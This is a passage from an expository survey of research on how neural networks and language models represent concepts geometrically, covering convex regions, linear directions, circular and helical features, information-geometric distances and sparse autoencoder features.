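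The formula also converts a step between words into a shift of the context vector. Multiplying (1,0) by the inverse matrix gives (4, −4). Adding this to a context vector raises the score of "queen" relative to "king" by 4 and doesn't change the score of "roi" relative to "king". Adding (1,0) itself would raise both relative scores by 1.

Even these assumptions leave *d* numbers undetermined in a space with *d* dimensions. Park, Choe and Veitch set them all to 1 and acknowledged that they had no principle for doing so.

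One study tested 27 concepts in the language model LLaMA-2. For every concept except the relation from a thing to its parts, the displacements between matching words pointed in a similar direction. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular. Adding the male-to-female displacement to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and moved "king" out of the top five.

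Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, showed that the right angles are weak evidence. They found the same near-perpendicular pattern when they applied the formula to invented categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and to random word vectors from an untrained model. Words for joy and words for sadness also came out nearly perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. The formula spreads the word vectors as evenly as possible over all directions, and random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. With 4,000 dimensions, their cosine typically differs from 0 by about 0.016.

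The objection doesn't affect the steering result, which doesn't depend on this pattern. But the theory covers only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress, and only concepts that pairs of single words can express. Some researchers still use the inner product, as in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026).

### Distances between predictions

More recent work derives distances from the model's predictions. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) point out that the same change in scores can change probabilities by different amounts. With two possible words, increasing the difference between their scores from 0 to 1 raises the probability of the higher-scoring word from 50% to 73%, but increasing it from 5 to 6 raises that probability only from 99.3% to 99.8%. A single inner product for the whole space would treat the two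 steps as equally long. The earlier method could also preserve the ratio between the probabilities of "roi" and "king" while shifting probability from both to an unrelated word.

Park, Nief and colleagues measure how far apart two context vectors are by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions. This is the average log ratio of the two probabilities of each word, weighted by the first prediction. It isn't a metric, because it depends on the order of the predictions. The divergence from a 50–50 prediction to a 90–10 prediction is 0.51, and in the other direction it is 0.37.

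This approach gives two kinds of straight line, one between context vectors and one between predictions. Suppose a model gives "Paris", "Berlin" and "the" probabilities of 0.64, 0.04 and 0.32 in one context, and 0.04, 0.64 and 0.32 in another. Averaging the context vectors gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which favours the word that suits both contexts. Averaging the predictions gives 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, which keeps the words that suit either. Whether a region is convex can depend on the kind of line used. The region where "the" has a probability below 0.4 contains both contexts but not the average of their vectors, so it is not convex under the first kind. It is convex under the second, because the average of two probabilities below 0.4 is also below 0.4.

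The distinction also gives a new way to steer with a probe. At each small step, "dual steering" multiplies the probe's weights by the inverse of a covariance matrix, as in the causal inner product, but uses a matrix in which each word counts in proportion to its current probability. If all words were equally likely, the two matrices would be the same. In tests on a language model and a model that matches images with text, dual steering preserved unrelated predictions better than adding the probe's weights directly. For example, when the researchers steered a verb towards its third-person form, the direct method also made the unrelated word "to" more likely.

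Dual steering still depends partly on the choice of coordinates. When a model is nearly certain of the next word, the covariance matrix is nearly singular, so Park, Nief and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it. This correction assumes the standard inner product, so stretching a coordinate changes the correction's effect.

Their experiments concern only the final step of each model. Picozzi extends the idea to earlier layers by measuring a small change to an activation by its effect on the next-word probabilities. The method uses the Fisher–Rao metric. A theorem by the mathematician Nikolai Chentsov shows that, apart from overall scale, this is the only measure of small differences between probability distributions that is unaffected by changes that preserve all the statistical information. In 99 tests on 11 models, the effects of small changes were between 0.95 and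 1.22 times the predicted size. When Picozzi ranked pairs of texts by the Fisher–Rao distance between their predictions, the rankings of two models correlated at 0.88 on average, compared with 0.62 for activations.

These distances stay the same under every rewriting because they depend only on what the model predicts. But similar predictions don't imply similar meanings. "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" are both likely to be followed by "Paris", so they may be very close by this measure even though one is about a country and the other about a building.

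### Consequences for regions and prototypes

Convexity depends only on which points lie between which others, so an affine change of coordinates preserves it. Researchers can therefore ask whether a network's concepts are convex without first choosing an inner product.

Sorting by the nearest prototype is less robust. In the earlier example with prototypes (0,0) and (4,3), the point (1,3) belonged to the second category because its squared distances to the prototypes were 10 and 9. If the second coordinate shrinks to a tenth, the squared distances become 1.09 and 9, and the point moves to the first category. The new categories are still convex but have different members. Membership can't change this way in the residual stream as long as the weights allow only rotations, reflections and uniform enlargements, but it can among keys. Mormann's polar spaces have the same weakness if distances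 determine the closest poles.

The ordinary topology of the space stays the same even under smooth bending, but it distinguishes far fewer shapes. Any two non-empty open convex regions with the same number of dimensions are topologically identical, such as an open disc and an open triangle, or either of these and an open half-plane. An open crescent is topologically identical to the disc too, even though it isn't convex. Topology therefore can't distinguish a convex region, which fits Gärdenfors's theory, from one that violates the theory by bending, but it can detect a region that is in several pieces or surrounds a hole.

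## Whether networks keep concepts in convex regions

Gärdenfors holds that people keep concepts in convex regions. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023), Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues developed a direct test of whether neural networks do the same, and applied it to models for images, movement, sound and text. *Nature Communications* published the final version in 2025.

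Tětková and colleagues tested decision regions. The decision region for "zebra" contains every activation that the network classifies as a zebra, including activations from horses it mistakes for zebras. They used the network's classifications instead of the correct labels because they wanted to know how the network divides up its activation space.

### Two measures of convexity

The Euclidean measure follows the definition of convexity. The researchers take two images that the network classifies as zebras and record their activations at some layer. They place ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two activations and pass each through the rest of the network. If the network classifies eight of the ten as zebras, the pair scores 0.8. The class's score is the average over many pairs. Stretching a coordinate doesn't change the score if the next layer's weights compensate,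 because evenly spaced points stay evenly spaced.

A straight line can pass through activations that no real image produces. The graph measure therefore uses only activations of real inputs. It links each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and finds the shortest path along these links between two members of a class. The pair's score is the share of points along this path that belong to the class. A directly linked pair scores 1, and a pair with no path between them scores 0.

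The graph and Euclidean measures of convexity can disagree. If a class forms an arch around a small cluster of another class, a straight line between the ends of the arch may cross the cluster, while the shortest path in the graph follows the arch. The class is then convex by the graph measure but not by the Euclidean one. The reverse happens if a class consists of two distant clumps in one convex region. Straight lines between the clumps stay in the region, but the graph may have no path between them, or only one that passes through another class. In the preprint, the two scores correlated at 0.57 across classes.

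The graph measure also requires more structure because it depends on which points are nearest neighbours. Rotating the space or enlarging it uniformly doesn't change these neighbours, but stretching one coordinate may.

### Why the last layer is always convex

All the networks in the test classify inputs in the same way. The last step computes a score a_k(z) for each class k, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the activation z. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, and the class with the highest score wins. Suppose class k beats class j at both x and y. For any point between them, with t between 0 and 1,

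a_k(tx + (1−t)y) = t·a_k(x) + (1−t)·a_k(y)
> t·a_j(x) + (1−t)·a_j(y) = a_j(tx + (1−t)y).

Class k therefore scores higher than class j there too, and every decision region in the last layer is convex. This would be true even with random weights, so a Euclidean score of 100% in the last layer is not evidence that the network has learned convex concepts.

Only earlier layers are informative, and their scores depend on the layers that follow. If all the later layers were affine, they would map straight lines to straight lines, so the regions would be convex in the earlier layers too. A Euclidean score below 100% reflects how much the later layers bend the boundaries between classes.

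The last layer also restricts what earlier layers can do. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) considers two classes that form interlocked rings, which no flat boundary can separate. A network with a linear last layer has to unlink the rings first. In three dimensions, continuous deformation can't do this unless the rings pass through each other, so a network with narrow layers has to fold the space, which maps different points to the same place. Some of the order in earlier layers may therefore result from what the classifier requires.

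### Scores in five networks

Each network had first learned from unlabelled data, for example by predicting hidden parts of an image or text. Tětková and colleagues tested it in this state by adding a linear classifier and training only that. They then fine-tuned the network, which means that they trained it further on labelled examples, and repeated the test. For the photographs, they used a version that others had already fine-tuned. The preprint gives these details:

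| Data | Network | Classes | Graph score with random labels | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 0.13% | 46.8%, 83.6% |
| Wrist movements | a convolutional network | 4 | 25.05% | 72.2%, 77.0% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 9.15% | 64%, 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 5.13% | 60%, 69% |
| Blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 12.74% | 85.3%, 93.5% |

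With random labels, which have nothing to do with the activations, the points on a path belong to a given class about as often as chance predicts, or one time in ten for ten classes. All the graph scores for the real labels were well above this baseline.

In the network for wrist movements, the Euclidean score before fine-tuning rose from about 80% at the first layer tested to the guaranteed 100% at the last. For blood cells, the graph score levelled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% afterwards. The supplement to the published version, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025), reports that convexity increased from layer to layer in all the networks and was higher after fine-tuning. The preprint describes one partial exception, the graph score for newsgroup posts, which stayed roughly constant before fine-tuning.

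However, a class can easily beat the random baseline without occupying a convex region. Random labels scatter each class over the whole space, so any class whose members lie close together will score higher. An arch-shaped class can even reach a graph score of 100%. In the supplement, the researchers divided 5,000 photographs into clusters in 24 ways and compared the graph score with the silhouette score, which is high if points are much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. The two scores had a correlation of 0.86. The graph score may largely measure how well separated the classes are, but the correlation doesn't settle this, because the silhouette score also tends to favour convex clusters.

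A region that is clearly not convex can also get a high Euclidean score. Suppose a class consists of two equal clumps, and the gap between them takes up a fifth of any line from one to the other. Half of all pairs lie in the same clump and score 100%. The other pairs score 80%, so the average is 90%. The 80% for wrist movements is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a network with non-convex classes would score.

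The results support the claim that classes occupy compact, roughly convex regions, especially in later layers and after fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence for Gärdenfors's thesis that natural concepts in particular are convex, because some classes, such as "moderate-to-vigorous physical activity", are researchers' categories rather than words people learn easily. Tětková and colleagues also did not compare natural classes with equally coherent unnatural ones, such as "red or green".

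### Convexity and later learning

Gärdenfors argues that convex concepts are easier to learn from a few examples. If this also holds for networks, classes that are more convex before fine-tuning should be easier to recognise after it. In the preprint, a class's convexity before fine-tuning correlated with the share of its members that the network recognised afterwards, at 0.22 for the graph measure of convexity and 0.24 for the Euclidean one.

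In the supplement, the graph measure of convexity has a correlation of 0.27 with accuracy across the 1,000 classes of photographs, so convexity accounts for about 7% of the variation in accuracy. Three estimates of how many dimensions each class occupies have correlations of at most 0.08.

The last layer's convexity before fine-tuning accounted for 69% of the variation in recognition accuracy after fine-tuning for wrist movements, 18% for blood cells, 12% for newsgroup posts, 7% for photographs and 1% for spoken digits. The highest figure rests on only four classes. The lowest is unsurprising because the fine-tuned network recognised almost every digit, which left hardly any variation to explain. Combining all the data gives 27%, but the graph score depends on the number of classes, so part of this link may reflect differences between the datasets.

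Jensen (2025) describes the result more strongly in the Technical University of Denmark's announcement, *Peeking inside AI brains*, saying it shows that a model learns a task better the more convex its regions are. But the correlations compare classes, not whole models, and they don't show that convexity causes better learning. Zebras, for example, may both form a convex region and be easy to learn because few other animals look like them.

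Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, also found that the convexity of a vision model's representations correlates with how well they match human behaviour. This correlation too may partly reflect how distinct the classes are.

### Activations as sums of convex mixtures

Gärdenfors divides a conceptual space into domains such as colour and shape, but the tests above treat a layer's activation space as a whole. In *The Conceptual VAE*, Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022) built domains into a network by giving it one dimension each for colour, size, shape and position, and trained it on images of coloured shapes. Each label, such as "red", had a bell curve on its domain's dimension, and training pulled the images with that label towards the curve. The colours separated neatly, but this only shows that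 a network can learn such a space if the training specifies the domains.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, looked for something similar in DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. DINOv2 cuts an image into small patches and computes an activation for each. Fel and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from only eight directions, chosen from a dictionary of 32,000. The reconstructions accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the activations.

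Fel and colleagues tested a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which the directions should be nearly perpendicular so that features interfere with each other as little as possible. But training made the directions less perpendicular than the random ones it started from. Some directions formed tight clusters, and some pairs, such as those for white shirts and black shirts, were almost opposite. The activations for the patches of a single image also formed a connected, low-dimensional set, even after the researchers removed information about each patch's position. They suggest that activations are blends of typical cases, which they call archetypes.

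Their Minkowski representation hypothesis sorts the archetypes into groups. For a patch of rabbit fur, one group might supply a blend of animals, another a blend of colours and a third a blend of textures. The activation x is the sum of these blends:

x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, with zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each active group i.

Here aᵢⱼ is archetype j in group i and zᵢⱼ is its share of the blend. Only a few groups are active at a time. The possible blends of a group fill a polytope, the smallest convex region that contains all the group's archetypes. The Minkowski sum of these polytopes is the set of all sums that take one point from each.

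Fel and colleagues cite Gärdenfors as an inspiration and compare archetypes to his prototypes. The groups in their example resemble his domains. But an archetype is typically a corner of its polytope, while Gärdenfors's prototypes usually lie inside their regions. The hypothesis also differs from the view that features are directions. A direction has no end, so adding more and more of a "rabbit" direction eventually produces an activation unlike any that a real image causes. Because a polytope is bounded, moving towards a rabbit archetype ends at the archetype.

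The main theoretical argument is based on how attention works. A head computes a value vector for each patch and outputs a weighted average of these vectors, with positive weights that add to 1. If a head has the values (0,0) and (4,0) and gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25, its output is (1,0). If another head averages (0,0) and (0,2) equally, its output is (0,1). The layer adds these outputs to get (1,1). With other weights, the sum could be any point inside a rectangle 4 units wide and 2 units high, which is the Minkowski sum of the line segments joining each head's two values.

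This argument doesn't establish the full hypothesis. The network computes new value vectors for each image, so the polytopes change from image to image, while the hypothesis requires a fixed set of archetypes. Transformer layers also contain a nonlinear step after attention, which can turn a polytope into another shape. DINOv2's training provides a more specific reason to expect archetypes, because it compares images and patches with large sets of learned prototypes, but this reason doesn't apply to models trained in other ways.

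Fel and colleagues also compared two routes between activations in DINOv2's last layer. Straight lines soon left the area where real activations lie, while shortest paths through nearest neighbours stayed close to it. They describe their evidence as compatible with the hypothesis but not proof of it, because other mechanisms could have the same effect. The shortest paths run from one real activation to the next, so they can hardly stray far. The result for straight lines is a problem for the simplest form of the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex sets is convex and straight lines between its points should stay inside it. The lines can leave the area of real activations if different patches use different groups, as the hypothesis allows, or if real activations fill only part of the sum. A curved surface without any archetypes would also explain the result.

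### Recovering the parts from the sum

Even if the hypothesis is true, it may be impossible to identify the groups from the activations alone. For example, the hexagon with corners (1,0), (2,0), (2,1), (1,2), (0,2) and (0,1) is the Minkowski sum of two triangles, one with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and the other with corners (1,1), (0,1) and (1,0). It is also the sum of three line segments, from (0,0) to (1,0), from (0,0) to (0,1) and from (1,0) to (0,1). If a network's possible activations filled this hexagon, someone who knew all of them still couldn't tell whether the network combines two groups of three archetypes or three groups of two.

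Even if we know the groups, we can't always tell which archetypes an activation combines. The centre of the hexagon, (1,1), is the sum of three different pairs of corners, one from each triangle, so this activation could represent three different combinations of archetypes.

The problem is smaller if the groups use independent directions, like the sides of the rectangle in the attention example, where each point splits into a horizontal and a vertical part in only one way. But the hypothesis assumes many more archetypes than dimensions, so they can't all be independent. Researchers can also record the output of each attention head separately, although a single head doesn't necessarily correspond to a single domain.

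### Categories as polytopes

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* summarises earlier work by Kiho Park and colleagues, who represent a category in a language model as a polytope with its members at the corners. "Bird", "mammal" and "fish", for example, could form a triangle. Park and colleagues also connect hierarchy with right angles. The step from "animal" to "bird" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal", so that making something more bird-like doesn't make it more or less of an animal.

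The shape alone is weak evidence, because any three points not on one line form a triangle. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any list of a few hundred words would form a polytope with one corner per word. The right angles are not much better, since Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found the same pattern for invented categories.

### Concepts as overlapping half-spaces

Bo Xiong, who proposed the lattice hypothesis in 2026, argues that a polytope represents a category's members but leaves out the attributes they share. His alternative uses formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory in which a concept is a set of objects paired with a set of attributes. The objects must be exactly those that have all the attributes, and the attributes must be exactly those that all the objects share.

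Suppose eagles have feathers, talons and wings for flight, sparrows have feathers and wings for flight, penguins have feathers and flippers, and bats have only wings for flight. Eagles and sparrows form a concept with the attributes "feathers" and "wings for flight". This concept is the "meet" of the feathered animals and the flying animals because it combines their attributes. The "join" of eagles and penguins keeps only the attribute they share, feathers, so it also includes sparrows. A collection of concepts in which any two have a meet and a join is called a lattice.

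Xiong represents each attribute in a language model by a direction d and a threshold τ. An object with the vector v has the attribute if v·d ≥ τ, so the objects with the attribute lie in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes is the overlap of several half-spaces. Such an overlap is always convex, so Xiong assumes convexity rather than finding it.

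The join makes the logic non-classical. If red, yellow and blue things each have only one attribute, which the others lack, then red and yellow things share no attributes. Their join therefore includes everything. "Blue and (red or yellow)" then covers all blue things, although nothing is both blue and red or both blue and yellow. This breaks the distributive law, just as enlarging convex regions to represent "or" does.

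Xiong proves that half-spaces for attributes always yield a lattice, but acknowledges in the proof that this is a standard result once each object's attributes are fixed. Even a random table of objects and attributes would yield a lattice. Evidence about language models therefore has to come from testing whether the half-spaces match real attributes.

To test this, Xiong took between 1,009 and 7,704 concepts from each of five areas of WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. He used the language model GPT-4o to select between 60 and 184 attributes per area, such as "can fly", and to label which concepts had them. He fitted a direction and a threshold for each attribute in three other language models. He measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases found.

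The half-spaces scored 78–83% for animals, plants and food, and 70–75% for events and kinds of cognition, compared with 45–50% for random directions. Simple boundaries therefore recover many attributes, but GPT-4o's judgements served as the correct answers, so the test partly measures whether language models agree with each other.

The next test was whether the half-spaces also capture hierarchy. Xiong's inclusion score measures how strongly one concept shows the attributes that are prominent in another. Unlike a distance, the score can depend on the order of the two concepts. Suppose "bird" has a value of 0.71 for feathers and −0.71 for talons, and "eagle" has 0.71 for both. The score is then 0.67 for eagles being birds and 0.50 for birds being eagles.

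This method recovered WordNet's hierarchy with F1 scores between 57% and 77%. In 14 of 15 comparisons, it did better than a simpler method based on averages. The exception was plants in the model Mistral-7B, where it scored 57.1% and the simpler method scored 60.5%.

The examples of meets and joins are less convincing as logic. The join of "dog" and "wolf" gives sensible generalisations such as "predator", "animal" and "canine". But nothing is both a horse and a zebra, so their meet should be empty. The method instead returns "horse", "pony", "stallion" and other words for horses. The meet of "eagle" and "falcon" contains both words, along with "hawk" and "osprey". These lists look more like words similar to the inputs than members of both categories.

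Xiong also notes that half-spaces may not suit cyclic concepts such as the months of the year. Moving further along a single direction never leads from December back to January.

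## Directions, circles and curved surfaces in language models

Cyclic concepts such as the months are also a problem for the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers use that term for several different claims, and the problem is more serious for some than for others. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Many of the papers they reviewed cite the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it.

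### Offsets, readouts and sums

One claim is that changing a property always moves the activation by the same offset, such as the offset from "king" to "queen". Linear probes rely on a different claim, that a linear function of the activation gives the property's value. Sparse autoencoders rely on a third, that each activation is a sum of a few directions.

A constant offset between paired words and a working readout are separate properties, and neither guarantees the other. If "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" lie on a line at 0, 1, 1 and 2, the step from male to female is always 1, but no threshold separates the female words from the male ones because "queen" and "man" are both at 1. If two male words are at (0,0) and (0,5) and their female counterparts are at (1,3) and (1,−2), the first coordinate gives the gender, but the offsets are (1,3) and (1,−7).

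If too many features are present at once, we may be unable to identify them from the sum of their directions. For example, suppose three features have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If all three are present with strength 1, the directions cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present. If only one is present, the activation points along its direction and we can identify it. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, as long as few of them are active together. This arrangement is called superposition.

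The evidence for linear structure varies with the property. Lee and colleagues list studies that found linear structure for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and political leaning. In GPT-J and OLMo, there is a linear map from countries to their capitals but not from companies to their chief executives. Such maps tend to appear for pairs of names that often occur together in the training text. Other studies found that some networks encode a word's position in concentric shells, and that several language models encode numbers on a spiral.

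Such exceptions refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, but not the weak version, that some are. Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute the weak version, since its defender can always say that a feature that isn't a direction was not one of the "some". They want each claim to specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data, and to state whether it is about information being present or being used. They also point out an unexplained mismatch between the theory, which predicts linear structure in the last layer, and practice, where probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers.

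### Weekdays and months on a circle

If the days of the week lie along a single direction, with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7, Sunday is the farthest day from Monday even though it comes right before it. A circle avoids this problem but needs two coordinates, the cosine and sine of an angle. If the seven days are evenly spaced around the circle, adding two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees, which takes Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday.

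Two coordinates could also encode two separate features, so *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines when a feature needs several dimensions. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. The paper gives latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts, and dog breeds as an example of parts that are never active together. A unit circle is irreducible because its coordinates depend on each other (if the first is 1, the second must be 0), and rotating the circle doesn't remove this dependence.

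The definition of an irreducible feature partly depends on the inner product, because it allows rotations but not skewed changes of coordinates. A feature that evenly fills a slanted parallelogram counts as irreducible, although skewed coordinates would make its two parts independent. This dependence matters less in the residual stream, where rotations can preserve a transformer's function but skewed changes generally can't.

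Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for irreducible features. They grouped the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary by cosine similarity and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In both models, the weekdays and the months lay in order around circles, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. They also gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems that involve adding days or months, and intervened on the circles in the activations. They concluded from the effects on the answers that the models use these circles to compute the answers.

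Later work complicates this conclusion. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a study by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues in which Llama solves such problems with ordinary base-10 addition, even though it represents the days or months in a circle. Both results could be right, because changing the circle may change which day or month the model starts from, and so its answer, even if the model does the addition elsewhere.

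The circles are counterexamples to the claim that every feature has a single direction. They are compatible with the broader claim that features add, which allows each feature a flat subspace of several dimensions. Engels and colleagues accept this broader claim and dispute only the original hypothesis's limit of one dimension per feature.

### Counting characters

When text is wrapped at a fixed width, researchers know exactly how many characters each line holds. A model needs this count to predict a line break, but its input is a series of numbers standing for words and word pieces, which doesn't show the layout. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. If the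 next word is "tin", it and the space before it bring the total to 46, so the model writes the word on that line. If the next word is "aluminum", the total would be 51, so the model starts a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, partly resembling a helix. Capturing 95% of the averages' variation took six dimensions. After the first layer, a linear readout still accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the count, which on its own would suggest that a single direction encodes it. A linear readout can succeed on such a curve if the curve keeps advancing in one direction while it twists.

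Removing the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its other predictions. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the averages for other character counts. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions.

Later layers can read more from a curve than from a straight line, because a linear readout can compute more functions of a variable when its curve bends into more dimensions (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025, *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*). If an activation contains only the count z, a linear readout can separate low counts from high ones but cannot pick out those between 50 and 60. If it also contains z², the readout 110z − z² − 3000 is positive exactly in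 that range.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also has a curve for the line width. Some attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a particular offset, which gives a high score when the remaining space is within a certain range. Together, several heads with different offsets give a precise estimate of the remaining space. The model then represents this space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If we plot the space r against the length w, the line r = w separates the words that fit from those that don't, so a linear readout can determine whether the next word fits.

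### When a curve has the topology of its variable

Modell and colleagues ask when, in general, the shape of a representation matches the variable it represents. They treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as hues with the angles between them. A map φ assigns each value a vector of length 1 in activation space. Their first hypothesis is that φ is continuous, so that small enough changes in the value produce arbitrarily small changes in the vector, and one-to-one, so that different values have different vectors. They also assume that the set of values is compact, which roughly means bounded and including its endpoints.

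Under these conditions, the values and their representations have the same topology. An interval of years becomes a curve that never crosses itself, a circle of hues becomes a closed loop, and seven separate values become seven separate points.

The theorem fails without compactness. Suppose the values are the numbers from 0 up to but not including 360, arranged on a line, and φ wraps them once around a circle. The map is continuous and one-to-one, but it turns a line segment into a loop. Adding the missing endpoint makes the segment compact, but then 0 and 360 land on the same point, so the map is no longer one-to-one.

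Modell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a standard fact of topology, so experiments need to test whether networks satisfy its hypotheses. The map φ must also depend only on the value. In a sentence containing "1950", the other words may add vectors to the activation or change the feature's strength, but they must not change the direction that represents "1950".

They tested the idea on GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999, which they isolated with a sparse autoencoder. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and measured each year's distance from 1900 along the links. The order of these distances had a rank correlation of over 0.99 with the true order of the years. This is strong evidence that the years lie in sequence, but a finite set of points can't show that the representation is continuous between them.

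They also examined an OpenAI model's numerical representations of colour names. The colours formed a rough loop in the order red, purple, blue, green, yellow and orange. But the researchers had removed greys and other colours with low saturation. These belong inside a circle of hues, so their removal may partly explain the hole in the loop.

### When distances match too

Topology allows any part of a curve to be stretched. To recover distances, Modell and colleagues add the hypothesis that, for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on the distance d between them:

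cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d²).

The function g must be smooth, decrease at zero, and be the same everywhere along the curve. The length of any path on the curve is then c = √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the corresponding path between values.

The proof divides the path into short steps and adds up their lengths. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. For a small d, the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)d², so the distance is about c·d. Every short step is therefore stretched by the same factor c, and so is the whole path.

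Distances along a curve can be right even if straight-line distances are misleading. For example, we can represent an angle z by the four coordinates

(cos z, sin z, cos 3z, sin 3z)/√2.

The cosine similarity of two angles that differ by d is (cos d + cos 3d)/2, so distances along this loop are exactly c = √5 (about 2.24) times the differences in angle, measured in radians. But the similarity is 0 for angles 90 degrees apart and 0.25 for angles 120 degrees apart, so the pair farther apart on the loop has the higher similarity. A theory that sorts things by the nearest prototype therefore has to specify whether it uses distance along the curve or straight through the space.

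GPT-2's representations of years passed the topological test but failed the test for distances, because recent years were spaced further apart than early ones. Modell and colleagues then replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1990 to 1999 is almost five times as long as that from 1900 to 1909. Distances along the curve then correlated at 0.99 with distances between the rescaled values. For dates of the year, the ordinary circular distance already gave a correlation of 0.97, while the match for colours was weaker.

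The logarithmic scale is plausible, but the researchers introduced it after the simpler one had failed. Any curve of finite length matches some measure of distance perfectly, because we can define the distance between two values as the length of the curve between them. As with Gärdenfors's dimensions, the match is informative only if there is independent evidence for the scale, such as human judgements of how far apart years seem. For dates and colours, the researchers also had to reduce the representations to a few dimensions before the distances fitted, and they found further structure in the dimensions they dropped.

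### How a sparse autoencoder divides a curve

A sparse autoencoder is poorly suited to representing a circle. It cannot give a direction negative strength, so two perpendicular directions in the circle's plane can produce only a quarter of the circle. Four directions, 90 degrees apart, can produce every point, but most points need two of them.

Engels and colleagues argue that training discourages this solution by penalising each active direction. Learning many directions around the circle and using only the closest one reduces the penalty. If only one may be active, eight evenly spaced directions leave an error of up to 38% of the radius, and 30 reduce it to about 10%. A larger dictionary can therefore keep dividing the same circle into narrower "features". Modell and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the feature splitting that researchers see when they enlarge a dictionary.

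Gurnee and colleagues found this effect in a real model, where ten dictionary features respond to different ranges of the character count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. For most counts, two features are active, and blending neighbouring features closely reproduces the curve. The division isn't arbitrary, since the ten features recur in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split further by line width. But treating them as ten separate concepts would miss that they all encode the same number. Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax" on the explanation.

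Grouping similar dictionary directions, as Engels and colleagues did, recovers some whole shapes. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) starts from labelled data instead. An ordinary probe predicts a fixed quantity, such as the year. Modell's method searches for all the functions of the year that a linear readout can predict well, then finds the direction that encodes each one. Together, these functions and directions trace a curve.

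Modell applied the method to Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 places in the United States. Linear readouts of the activations approximately recovered individual decades as well as the year, and the readouts for places picked out many individual states. This fits the idea that curves bend to make ranges of values easy to read. The method requires labels for the concept, and its theory assumes that the concept is statistically independent of everything else in the activation. Release dates probably violate this assumption, because music styles change over time.

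*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) fits regions instead of curves. It encloses a concept's activations in a cone and sets a lower and an upper limit on their length. The lower limit generally makes the region non-convex, because the midpoint between two vectors of equal length is shorter than either, so it can fall below the limit. On average, the regions contained 94% of new examples of their concept. But the regions for visual concepts barely separated examples from non-examples. In tests with equal numbers of each, only 50–55% of the images inside a concept's region were examples.

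### Helices and ribbons in arithmetic

A helix can represent both a number's size and its last digit, which repeats every ten numbers. Suppose a helix has a radius of 1, makes a full turn every ten numbers and rises by 1 per turn. The number 23 is then at distance 1 from 33 but about 2.06 from 28, which lies on the opposite side. The helix is topologically a line, so only its distances capture the fact that 23 and 33 end in the same digit.

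In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested for such shapes in addition and multiplication with numbers from 0 to 99. They examined 108 quantities, including operands, digits and carries, at five layers of GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They took all activations from the equals sign, just before the answer. They asked whether they could decode each quantity, what shape it formed, whether the shape belonged to that quantity or to a related one, and whether the answer depended on it.

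They could decode the quantity in 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity. For the later questions, they repeated the analysis after two adjustments to the activations, so the counts below include closely related cases.

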